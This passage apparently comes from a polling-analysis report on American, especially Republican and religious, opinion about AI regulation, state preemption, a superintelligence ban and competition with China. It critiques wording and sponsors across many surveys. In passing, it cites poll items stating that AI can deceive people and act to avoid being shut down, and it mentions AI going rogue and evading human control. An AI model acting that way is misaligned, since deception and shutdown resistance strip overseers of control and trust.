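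These results don't contradict the IFS polls as much as they appear to. TechNet never asked whether Congress should block state laws, and a single national policy could be strict. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws without setting any national rules, so a voter could consistently prefer national rules and oppose the moratorium. TechNet's main question also offered no "both" or "don't know" option, and it described the state option as "50 individual states mandating" policies, which sounds chaotic. In Common Sense Media's poll, 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, but anyone with that view had to choose one level of government in TechNet's survey.

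TechNet also overstated its findings. It announced that 68% of Americans thought states and localities "should not set security standards" for AI, but the statement respondents saw was about "national security standards", which most Americans would expect the federal government to set. The statement also combined two claims, that states may lack the knowledge and that they shouldn't set the standards, so respondents couldn't accept one and reject the other.

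The sponsors on each side chose questions that suited them, but their results are consistent. Most Republicans would probably like one good national law. When pollsters ask about blocking state laws without mentioning anything in return, more Republicans oppose the idea than support it, and many are unsure. Nobody seems to have asked Trump voters how strict a national law must be before they would give up their state's laws for it, which is the question Congress faces.

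TechNet's June survey also included 591 evangelicals, enough for a margin of error of about ±4 points before weighting, but its published findings break down answers by party and not by religion.

At least one industry-funded poll has found support for more regulation. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) describes a poll, sponsored by the AI company Anthropic, in which 75% of Massachusetts voters supported a state bill that would require major developers to create safety frameworks. Anthropic has long favored more oversight than many of its competitors. Massachusetts votes heavily Democratic, so the poll is weak evidence of what Trump voters think.

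*TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) found that majorities in Republican congressman Jay Obernolte's California district opposed his efforts to weaken the state's protections against catastrophic AI risk. The poll's sponsor, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), opposes his preemption bill, and the 866 likely voters polled presumably included many Democrats.

### From child safety to catastrophic risk

Support for protecting children doesn't by itself show what conservatives think about catastrophic AI risk. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide is a familiar kind of defective product that parents can easily picture. A voter can want to punish its maker and still think that fears of AI escaping human control are science fiction. The Trump administration has tried to separate the two issues. It promised to leave state child-safety laws alone, but sent Utah lawmakers a memo opposing a bill that covered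 both child safety and catastrophic harm.

The December survey does ask about catastrophes directly. It described five harms and asked whether the company responsible should face "major financial fines or penalties". Toscano and Stone report these national results:

| What the AI did | Support for major penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
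| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Voters were as willing to punish a company for a rogue AI as for a teenager's suicide. Support for punishment tended to be higher in the red states than nationally, particularly for the suicide and the two catastrophes. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet, reported this as support from Republican voters in those states. Republicans there probably do support it, but the scenario results cover voters of all parties.

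Oddly, 43% wanted major penalties for bad study help. Some respondents may want to punish AI companies for any mistake, which would inflate support in every row. Still, support was 27 points higher for suicide than for study help, so many people took the severity of the harm into account.

These answers show support for making companies pay after a disaster, but they don't show that voters expect one. A fine would be useless after a catastrophe large enough to destroy the company or the courts. The people who worry most about AI want governments to prevent such harms, usually by having systems tested before release.

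The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) asked voters about safety vetting of AI systems on May 7, 2026, after news that the White House was considering it. In *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*, 90% of Trump voters supported the White House's proposal and 3% opposed it, compared with 79% and 5% of Harris voters. Support was probably higher among Trump voters because the question linked the proposal to Trump's White House. When IFS asked about testing without mentioning the White House, the two groups supported it equally. Across all voters, 88% wanted tests for risks to national security and 87% for effects on children and families.

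Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters from May 8 to 10 for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards. The group's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports that 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced AI systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards. This question offered real alternatives, but it followed questions about terrorists using AI and about Trump's support for safeguards. A later question offered a choice between two strict forms of government review and "neither", which 9% chose. More respondents would surely have rejected both forms if the question had included a lighter option.

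The survey also asked whether the government should have the authority to delay an AI system's release if national security experts determined that it posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. Among these Republicans, 81% said yes and 8% said no. Most Republican voters thus accept that the government may sometimes delay a release for reasons unrelated to children. But the question covered only dangers that experts had already found, so the answers don't show what these voters think the government should do when experts disagree, or when a company wants to build a system whose dangers nobody can yet measure.

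## Support for halting superintelligence among Republicans and religious Americans

Two advocacy groups have asked Americans whether AI development should stop short of superintelligence. In the fall of 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported that 64% of adults said companies should never build superhuman AI or should build it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) reported that 66% of likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards, while 21% preferred a ban on more powerful AI. These results are compatible because FLI's 64% includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it was confirmed safe, and they could also prefer safety standards to a ban. Separating them from people who want a ban gives a better idea of how many Republicans want a halt.

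### The Future of Life Institute's survey

Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 adults online for FLI from September 29 to October 5, 2025, reaching some by text message and others through a panel. The firm's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), describes all respondents as randomly selected but doesn't name the list or panel they were drawn from. People randomly selected from a panel of volunteers aren't a random sample of all adults, so the stated margin of error of ±2.2 points may be too small.

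Most people have no settled opinion about superintelligence, so the firm first described it. The description called it "superhuman AI" and gave examples such as scientific discovery, strategy and the design of better AI. Respondents also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, and that many researchers think it could arrive within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. The description ended with the enormous benefits supporters expect and the extreme risks critics warn of.

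This wording was fairer than that of many advocacy polls, though the forecast of a sudden leap probably alarmed some people. Respondents also rated lists of benefits and risks, and gave the two about equal weight. For example, 67% thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 66% thought the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to.

On the main question, the 64% consisted of 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who thought companies should develop it only after confirming they could control it and make it safe. Another 16% wanted development to go ahead, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and the firm labeled a further 16% "ambiguous". People were a little more relaxed about AI that only equals human experts, with 17% saying never and 40% wanting a halt until companies can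 show it is safe.

Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among the best scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI to be developed never or only once confirmed safe, compared with 49% of the worst scorers. Two of the correct answers were that AI can already deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, which people who had followed warnings about AI were more likely to know. The gap may therefore reflect exposure to those warnings rather than a better general understanding of AI.

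Respondents then rated several approaches to AI development, one at a time. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, while 12% opposed strong regulation. An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe had 64% support (on a different question from the one that produced the other 64%). At least 37% of adults therefore supported both heavy regulation and a pause, so it is hard to tell which they would pick.

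Among respondents who said they worked on AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was their most popular approach, so some of them must have supported both.

### Why the people who want to go ahead lean Republican

Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among both Republicans and Democrats. But of the 16% of adults who wanted superhuman AI to go ahead, 47% were Republicans. This 16% was also disproportionately male (66%) and young (39% were aged 18 to 34).

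The 47% is the Republican share of the 16% of adults who want to go ahead with superhuman AI, not the share of all Republicans who do. Republicans who want to go ahead therefore make up about 7.5% of all adults (47% of 16%). If 38% of the sample was Republican, about 20% of Republicans wanted to go ahead, compared with 14% of everyone else. Republicans would then be noticeably keener on superhuman AI than other people, but four in five would still not favor going ahead.

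People who want superhuman AI to go ahead may also want it regulated. Only 12% of adults opposed strong regulation, so at least a quarter of those who wanted superhuman AI to go ahead did not oppose such regulation.

The 64% who said superhuman AI should never be developed, or only once it is confirmed safe, had about the same mix of political views as the country. The share of Republicans who took this position was therefore probably not far from 64%, though the firm's profiles don't give that figure directly. Party made a difference mainly among people who didn't want a halt. The "ambiguous" group leaned Democratic (44%) and wanted government agencies to decide how AI is developed, while the group that wanted to go ahead leaned Republican and wanted technology companies to decide.

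Some of the enthusiasts may not be genuine. More than a third of them claimed advanced or expert knowledge of AI, but people who did badly on the quiz were more likely to want to go ahead (23%) than people who did well (13%). Bryson Gillette notes that people who claim the most experience with AI tend to hold views similar to those of low scorers. Careless respondents could produce this pattern by claiming expertise and then answering the quiz at random. Bogus respondents also tend to say they voted for the winner, so they might slightly inflate the number of young Republicans in the group.

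### Standards, a ban or nothing

AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on June 10 and 11, 2026. Its forced-choice questions included every pairing of three policies. Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and AI developers would face no new rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", the law would require safety and security measures for the most advanced models. Under a "ban", building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal until research proved them safe.

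The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the results by party. The first number in each pair below is the percentage who chose the option in the left-hand column or agreed with it.

| Option | Alternative | Republicans | Democrats | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they show they can control it | Disagree | 83–8 | 84–8 | 82–8 |
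| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 77–9 | 82–7 | 78–8 |
| Required government review before release | Voluntary review | 62–24 | 70–19 | 65–22 |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 56–24 | 73–11 | 63–17 |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory standards | 18–69 | 26–64 | 21–66 |

The survey included 339 Republicans. AIPI's margin of error of ±4.2 points for the whole sample implies about ±7 for them, so the small party gaps in the table could be due to chance. The gap on the choice between the ban and no regulation is too large for that. Trump voters answered almost exactly as Republicans did, choosing the ban over no regulation by 56% to 24% and standards over the ban by 66% to 19%, according to the AI Policy Institute's (2026) crosstabs.

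These results partly confirm the FLI survey's description of people who want development to go ahead. When the choice was between a ban and no regulation, Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to choose no regulation, and men were far more likely to choose it than women (26% to 10%). Young voters were no more likely to choose it than voters overall, so FLI's finding that enthusiasts tend to be young may be specific to its sample. When the alternative was standards instead of a ban, support for no regulation fell to 9% among Republicans and 7% among Democrats, so most Republicans who oppose a ban don't oppose standards.

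Many Republicans would prefer a ban to no regulation, though for most it was not the first choice. If people rank the three policies consistently, and those who most want a ban or no regulation would choose standards over the opposite extreme, then about 18% of Republicans put the ban first and 9% put no regulation first. When the choice was between only those two, support rose by 38 points for the ban and 15 points for no regulation. Nearly all of that increase must have come from Republicans who prefer standards, so they favor a ban over no regulation by about 38 to 15. The same calculation for Democrats gives 47 to 4.

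The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about voters as a whole. It interprets support for the ban as mostly a refusal to leave AI unregulated. Responses to its questions on data centers support this reading. 49% of Republicans wanted to keep new data centers out of their community when the alternative was to allow them with no AI rules, but only 29% did when the alternative included AI safeguards.

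However, the descriptions of the options favored standards. AIPI says it generally paired each option with its strongest objection, but it gave no objection to standards, such as cost or delay, when it asked people to choose between standards, a ban and no regulation. It also said standards would keep AI from helping to make bioweapons and from evading human control, but named no particular harm that a ban would prevent. More than 18% of Republicans might well have chosen a ban if AIPI had described it as the only sure way to prevent those disasters.

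AIPI also asked about a bill to require safety tests before release, this time telling respondents that opponents thought it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Republicans still supported the bill by 72% to 14%.

### How four phrases draw four majorities

Among the Republicans surveyed, 83% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can control it, and 69% chose standards over a ban. At least 52% must have done both, so the 83% can't all be counted as supporting a halt.

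Their answers may be consistent, because people can agree on "not until proven safe" and disagree about how to enforce it. A voter who agrees might want a law against building the system, or might think that a required safety test before release would be enough. The 34% in the FLI survey who wanted superhuman AI only after confirmation that it was safe could differ in the same way. The statement is also hard to reject, since disagreeing implies that companies may build something they can't control. Because AIPI asked people to agree or disagree, the tendency to agree that Hill and Roberts measured may also have raised the total.

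Somebody also has to judge whether a company has met the condition. About a fifth of adults in the FLI survey trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with 29% of conservatives and 31% of Republican women. A person who would never believe that the condition had been met is in practice asking for a permanent halt, even if they chose the softer answer.

The word "pause" calls for action, but it sounds brief. In the FLI survey, a majority of respondents nationally supported a pause when they could support other approaches as well. It wasn't among the top three approaches for Republicans, which were, in order, heavy regulation, regulation like that for software, and regulation like that for drugs. It was in the top three among women, people without college degrees and people with household incomes under $50,000.

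Republican support for a legal ban depends heavily on the alternatives offered. AIPI asked the same people two questions that described a ban in virtually the same way but gave them different alternatives. Republican support was 56% in one and 18% in the other. A press release could accurately report either figure as "Republican support for banning more powerful AI".

The ban AIPI asked about was also very broad. It would forbid anything more powerful than the systems of June 2026, which would stop the next version of every leading chatbot, including those that nobody considers superintelligent. Some voters who rejected it might accept a law that bans only superintelligence and applies standards to all other AI. Neither AIPI nor FLI asked people to choose between that combination and standards alone, although the combination is closer to what most campaigners for a prohibition want.

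The "standards" option loses very little support when the alternative changes, because it appeals both to people who want a ban but expect to settle for less and to people who dislike regulation but think a few rules are sensible. It is also vague, so people who choose it can want very different outcomes. Strict standards could halt development if no company could meet them, while weak ones might change nothing.

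The firmest supporters of a halt are the 30% of adults who told Bryson Gillette "never" and the 21% of likely voters who preferred a ban even to mandatory standards. The questions differ too much to average the two figures, but both suggest a committed minority of between a fifth and a third of the public. Among Republicans, the best available figure is AIPI's 18%, or about 11% to 25% with the margin of error.

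### Polls on a ban, a slowdown and a treaty

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

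Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 63% among Republicans, 72% among Democrats and 70% among independents and others.

This is the most direct evidence of Republican support for a legal halt to superintelligence, and 63% is surprisingly high for a bill by two of the most left-wing members of Congress. But respondents could only support or oppose the bill. Like AIPI's 56% for a ban over no regulation, the result therefore doesn't show that Republicans prefer a ban to standards. The bill would also create a regulator and safety rules, which may have appealed to people who care little about superintelligence.

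Common Dreams doesn't report whether respondents were told that the bill was Sanders's. If they weren't, Republican support could fall once Republicans learn that it is. Associating a halt with Trump might raise their support. In the May 2026 poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 77% of Republican voters supported a plan, described to them as Trump's, to test advanced AI before release. Nobody seems to have compared Republican support for the same halt when it is attributed to Sanders and when it is attributed to Trump.

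Bryson Gillette ran another survey in late September 2026, this time of 1,000 registered voters. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The FLI survey's 64% includes people who want superintelligence built only once it is confirmed safe. They might not say they oppose companies building it, so the lower figure doesn't show that opposition had fallen.

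Majorities are larger when the poll question is about caution or safety rather than stopping AI development. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), 8 in 10 voters preferred careful AI development to advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, though Republicans were more willing than Democrats to move ahead rapidly. In AIPI's September 2026 poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), 73% of Republicans put safety before innovation. *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026), which reports a CBS News poll, says in its headline that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

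Republicans may be less willing to support a treaty against superintelligence than a ban at home. Campaigners usually want other countries to stop too, and the Sanders bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. In June, AIPI asked about a much milder idea, working with other countries on shared safety standards. AIPI compared these standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, and included the objection that they might constrain the United States while China carried on. Republicans supported the idea by 49% to 33%, well below their support for safety tests at home.

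In May, Fox News (2026) asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries on AI regulation and acting independently. About 6 in 10 Republicans preferred to act independently, and about 6 in 10 Democrats preferred to coordinate. As with the ban, Republicans were fairly receptive to cooperation when asked whether they supported it, but less so when offered an alternative they liked more. Neither poll asked about a treaty to halt superintelligence.

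### The October 2025 statement

FLI released its survey alongside a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The prohibition would stay in place until there was scientific consensus about safety and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

Under the second condition, low public support is a reason to keep the prohibition in place, so opinion polls become part of the argument. Bryson Gillette sorted its respondents into people who were "bought in" and "not bought in", and FLI therefore had an interest in a low "bought in" figure. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, went beyond the data when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5% chose building it "as quickly as possible", but the other 95% includes people who would let companies proceed in the normal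 way and everyone who was ambiguous or unsure.

The signers included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two conservative commentators with large followings on the populist right, and Paolo Benanti, a papal adviser on AI. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim also signed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes Moore as one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, and treats the statement and the survey as further evidence of strong concern on the religious right. (Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses that FLI donates to its publisher.)

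These signatures are good evidence of what a few prominent people think, but poor evidence of their followers' views. FLI wanted a politically diverse list and could choose whom to approach, and the list doesn't show how many other conservative or religious leaders declined. Many of Bannon's listeners and Kim's fellow evangelicals have probably never heard of the statement. Those who have may disagree with it. Many Catholics, for example, view Pope Leo favorably but support deportations that he criticized. Benanti's signature doesn't commit the Church either, since Leo's encyclical doesn't call for a ban.

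The FLI survey can't show that the signers influenced anyone, because its interviews ended before the statement came out. Measuring their influence would take an experiment like the one suggested for Pope Leo, with Bannon's or Beck's name in place of his.

Even the signers seem to have had different policies in mind. Moore called creating superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary", which sounds close to a call for a permanent ban. Kim warned against racing ahead without "clear and morally informed parameters", which many supporters of standards would endorse. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Poll respondents, who have only a few seconds to consider "ban" or "until proven safe", probably interpret the wording in different ways too.

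### No breakdown by faith

No published survey appears to break down support for halting superintelligence by religion. Bryson Gillette's profiles for FLI cover party, age, sex, race, education and use of AI. AIPI's crosstabs cover sex, party, race, education, age and 2024 vote. Common Dreams gives the Data for Progress results by party. These polls therefore don't show whether evangelicals, Catholics or regular churchgoers support a halt more or less than other Americans do.

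AIPI's figures for all Republicans set only loose limits on what evangelical Republicans might think. If evangelicals are about 36% of Republicans, at least 53% of them must agree that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can control it, because otherwise the Republican total couldn't reach 83%. But the share of evangelical Republicans who prefer a ban to standards could be anywhere from zero to 50%. Both calculations ignore sampling error.

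*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* linked religiosity to support for bans, but its questions covered only AI that might have feelings, so the finding doesn't establish whether religious Americans support halting superintelligence.

AIPI could start to fill this gap by asking respondents whether they are born-again or evangelical and repeating its three choices. One survey of the same size could miss a difference of nearly 10 points between evangelicals and other voters, but pooling three or four surveys would reduce the difference that could be missed to 5 or 6 points.

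## Trump voters, the MAGA divide and competition with China

Republican leaders often argue that strict AI rules would let China overtake the United States. A voter can fear AI and still accept this argument, so a poll about the danger alone doesn't show what people would give up to reduce it. In September 2026, Politico published a poll that covered the danger, a pause and falling behind. Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15. AI was in the news that week. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called on American companies to cooperate on slowing down, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had endorsed the idea.

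The figures below come from Landymore and from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

| Response | All adults | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Development should continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits | 31% | 40% | 28% |

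The 63% consists of 17% who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to say "almost certain", so the gap between them comes from the milder answers. "Moderate" can mean very different odds to different people, as can the "may" in the 2023 Ipsos statement.

If about a third of the respondents had voted for each candidate, the ten-point gap on risk has a margin of error of about ±5 points and is probably real. The fourteen-point gap on a pause is probably real too. But the four-point lead for a pause among Trump voters has a margin of about ±7 points, so they may be evenly split or lean slightly against a pause.

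At least 16% of Trump voters saw a moderate or greater risk but didn't choose a pause (60% minus 44%). They could be the same 16% who chose neither option, worried about AI but undecided about what to do, so the figures don't show that they knowingly accept the danger for the sake of the benefits. The question also tied a pause to the claim that AI is already good enough, so some people who wanted development to stop for a while may not have chosen a pause because they disagreed with that claim.

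Politico asked separately whether it would be acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that Americans were split, and that many, "particularly President Donald Trump's voters", prioritized staying ahead of countries such as China. Most Trump voters in this poll thought AI might destroy humanity, and they were also more inclined than others to prioritize staying ahead.

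### What happens when the question mentions China

Some pollsters present competition with China as a reason to move fast on AI. Others tell respondents that the United States might lose its lead if it is cautious, which makes caution harder to choose because respondents have to accept that possible loss.

Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 what the top priority of American AI policy should be. Given two options, 80% chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" and 19% chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations".

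*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that majorities of every group preferred careful AI development to fast development, though Republicans were more willing than Democrats to move fast. The article gives no percentage for Republicans, but the totals limit what it can be. Republicans and independents who lean Republican were 41% of the sample. Even if everyone who chose speed had been a Republican, only about 46% of Republicans would have chosen it. If 10% of Democrats and 15% of independents chose speed, which seems more realistic, the Republican figure would be about 30%, leaving roughly 70% for care.

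The wording of this question favors the cautious option because it includes no downside to careful development. A Republican could choose careful development and assume that the United States would stay ahead of China anyway. The phrase "within the United States" also makes the cautious option sound like putting Americans first.

In April 2026, Change Research, a polling firm that mostly serves Democratic and progressive clients, asked 2,702 registered voters more bluntly whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if these might hand China the lead. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of all voters did, and that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In March 2025, the same firm had found that majorities in every party wanted stricter rules even if these might make American companies less competitive globally.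 The 2026 claim about Republicans is weaker than the 2025 claim of a majority, so naming China may have reduced Republican support for the rules. But the surveys were about a year apart, and Republicans may have changed their minds for other reasons.

Two polls posed similar trade-offs without mentioning China. Gallup ran the first with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American leadership in technology and so has no obvious interest in making people look cautious. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. The AI Policy Institute ran the second on September 15 and 16, 2026, just as Politico's poll was finishing.

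| Source | What stood against caution | Republican answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Faster development | 79% for keeping the rules |
| *Trump and AI* | Innovation | 73% for safety, 18% for innovation |
| Fox News | A lead over China | A majority for care, perhaps 70% |
| Swartz | Possibly losing the lead to China | More for strict rules than against |
| The Express Tribune | The benefits of advanced AI | Trump voters 44% for a pause, 40% for continuing |

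Republicans seem less cautious about AI when a question gives China more prominence. But the closest result in the table comes from a question about AI's benefits. It was close because the cautious option was a pause, which demands much more than keeping rules or taking care. What a pollster asks Republicans to support probably matters at least as much as whether the question mentions China.

Comparing different polls can't show how much mentioning China changes people's answers, because the polls also differ in date, sample and wording. To measure that, a pollster would have to give the same trade-off to two random halves of one sample and mention China to only one half. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort associated with former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, nonetheless concluded from an earlier poll that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support" for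 restrictions, though it added that rapid development was still a minority position. In that poll, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. The AI Policy Institute, which wants more restrictions, gave TIME a poll that similarly found voters in both parties doubted that competing with China required unconstrained development. The two sponsors favor different policies, which makes their agreement somewhat more credible.

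None of these questions specifies whether China would slow down too. Some Trump voters who rejected a pause may have imagined the United States stopping alone, and might accept one that bound both countries. Others may distrust any Chinese promise and would still oppose a pause.

### How much Republicans care about the lead

Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say it is important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. For *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults from its probability panel in June. It found that 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners considered US leadership extremely or very important, and another 32% considered it somewhat important. Among Democrats, the figures were 34% and 35%.

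This is a real difference, but 54% is not overwhelming for a goal that the party's president describes as a race for global dominance. It also leaves room for caution. If the same people had answered Pew's question and the AI Policy Institute's, at least 27% of Republicans would have both called the lead very important and put safety before innovation. Swartz found the same combination among voters in general. Most wanted to preserve America's lead and slow China's progress, but most chose safety when they had to give something up.

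Americans differ more by age than by party on this question. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Republicans are older than Democrats on average, so age may explain some of the party gap.

Only 17% of Republicans told Pew that the United States was ahead of China in developing AI. Another 30% thought China was ahead, 20% thought the two were about equal and 33% weren't sure. Pollsters who ask whether voters would risk "America's lead" are therefore asking about a lead that at most about a sixth of Republicans believe exists. The rest may answer as if the question were about catching up. That could make them more eager to hurry, or more inclined to think that a little more caution would do no harm, since the lead is already gone.

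Trump's voters also differ in their views of China. In a study of divisions among Trump voters and registered Republicans for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Arm and Knee (2025) describe a group of newer supporters who are younger, more racially diverse and more favorable toward China than the party's core, and more likely to have voted for Democrats recently. A warning about China would presumably do less to turn this group against AI rules than older, longer-standing Republicans, though Arm and Knee's description of the group doesn't test this.

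### Allies and rivals

Gallup also asked how the United States should develop its AI technology. Nationally, 42% wanted to work with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% preferred a smaller group of the closest allies and 14% wanted the country to work alone. Fifty-eight percent of Democrats favored a broad coalition, compared with 30% of Republicans.

Vigers and Lall note that Republicans still preferred working with some group of allies to working independently, which only 19% chose. If 25% of Republicans picked none of the three options, the same share as nationally, then about 26% wanted the smaller group and about 56% favored working with either group of allies.

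The Gallup result seems to conflict with the Fox News poll of May 2026, in which about 6 in 10 Republicans preferred acting independently on AI regulation to coordinating with other countries. Differences between the questions could explain this. Gallup specified friendly countries, while Fox's "other countries" could include China. Gallup also offered a middle option, and it asked about building AI, whereas Fox asked about regulating it. A Republican who wants to build better AI with Britain and Japan, but doesn't want foreign governments writing American rules, would favor cooperation in the Gallup poll and acting independently in the Fox poll.

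For the same reason, even the Democrats' 58% shouldn't count as support for a treaty against superintelligence. An alliance to develop AI could be aimed at beating China, but a treaty to halt development would have to include China. Gallup didn't offer respondents an option like that.

### MAGA Republicans and the rest

The comparisons so far have treated Republicans or Trump voters as one bloc. Pollsters increasingly divide them by whether they identify with MAGA, and the two groups disagree sharply about the president. Fox News (2026) polled 1,211 registered voters in September and found these levels of approval for Trump's performance.

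| Subject | MAGA Republicans | Other Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| His job as president | 98% | 53% |
| Foreign policy | 91% | 47% |
| Immigration | 92% | 69% |
| Inflation | 69% | 26% |

The margin of error is ±6 points for MAGA Republicans, ±6.5 for other Republicans and about ±9 for the difference between them, so all four gaps are too large to be due to chance. About 58% of Republicans must have taken the MAGA label for the two groups' approval figures to average 79%, the figure for all Republicans. Approval of Trump is also more closely associated with MAGA identity than with ideology, since 87% of "very conservative" voters approved of him. Among white evangelicals, 64% did, which is a good reason not to assume that MAGA results also describe evangelicals.

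On AI, the best comparison is about data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI systems run on. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) asked 1,000 people in September whether they would support one in their community. Republicans opposed it by 52% to 18%. The strongest MAGA supporters were the most receptive group in the poll, but they also opposed it, by 42% to 25%.

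Because those strong supporters are mostly Republicans, comparing them with all Republicans understates how much they differ from the rest of the party. If they made up 40% of Republicans, the other 60% must have opposed a local data center by about 59% to 13%. With only 1,000 respondents, both groups would be small, perhaps 150 and 225 people, but the 17-point gap in opposition would still exceed its margin of error of about ±10 points before weighting.

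Trump's firmest supporters are more open than other Republicans to having AI data centers built nearby, but most of them still don't favor it. This result is weaker evidence about attitudes to AI risk, because some of the opposition isn't specific to AI. People cited distrust of AI and the companies behind it, but they also cited land use, natural resources and electricity bills, which would be reasons to object to other large industrial plants too.

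A second difference between the groups may mostly reflect their views of Trump rather than of AI. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 57% of MAGA supporters had a great deal or some confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, compared with 36% of all voters. Conservatives don't usually trust federal regulators more than other people do, so these respondents probably trusted this government because Trump ran it. Fox found that the country's overall confidence had hardly changed since 2023, when Joe Biden was president, but that could easily be because Republicans' confidence rose while Democrats' fell.

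People who trust Trump's administration to regulate AI have less reason to object when it does, which could give some encouragement to anyone hoping to win MAGA voters' support for AI safeguards. The Institute for Family Studies similarly found in May 2026 that Trump voters were even more supportive than Harris voters of safety tests that its question linked to the White House. But the same loyalty would work against any safeguard that Trump opposed.

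### Populism and the MAGA label

Commentators often attribute hostility to AI on the right to populism. The MAGA figures are not a good measure of populist opinion, even though MAGA is a populist movement.

Researchers usually measure populist attitudes with statements about whether politicians and the powerful look after themselves, whether ordinary people should make the important decisions, and whether politics is a struggle between good and evil. A person needs to score fairly high on all three to count as a populist. Someone who thinks politicians are crooks but would rather leave decisions to experts is only cynical. The statements don't need to mention a party or a leader, so a supporter of Bernie Sanders could score as high as a supporter of Trump.

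The MAGA question measures whether people belong to a movement whose leader is now president, and this changes how his supporters answer questions about people in power. Brookings' *MAGA Republicans won the party but may lose the future* cites a YouGov poll from May in which 82% of MAGA Republicans said Trump was not using his office for personal gain, compared with 41% of other Republicans. The belief that leaders enrich themselves at the public's expense is an important part of populism, yet MAGA Republicans were far more trusting on this question. They may be as suspicious of elites as ever but not count Trump as one. The same people might answer differently if asked about "politicians" in general, depending on whom they had in mind.

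This matters for AI because populism and loyalty to Trump could push opinion in opposite directions. A simple equation makes the problem clearer. Suppose support for strict AI rules depends on both:

$$\text{support} = a + b_P \times \text{populism} + b_L \times \text{loyalty}$$

The gap between MAGA Republicans and other Republicans is then

$$\text{gap} = b_P(P_M - P_O) + b_L(L_M - L_O)$$

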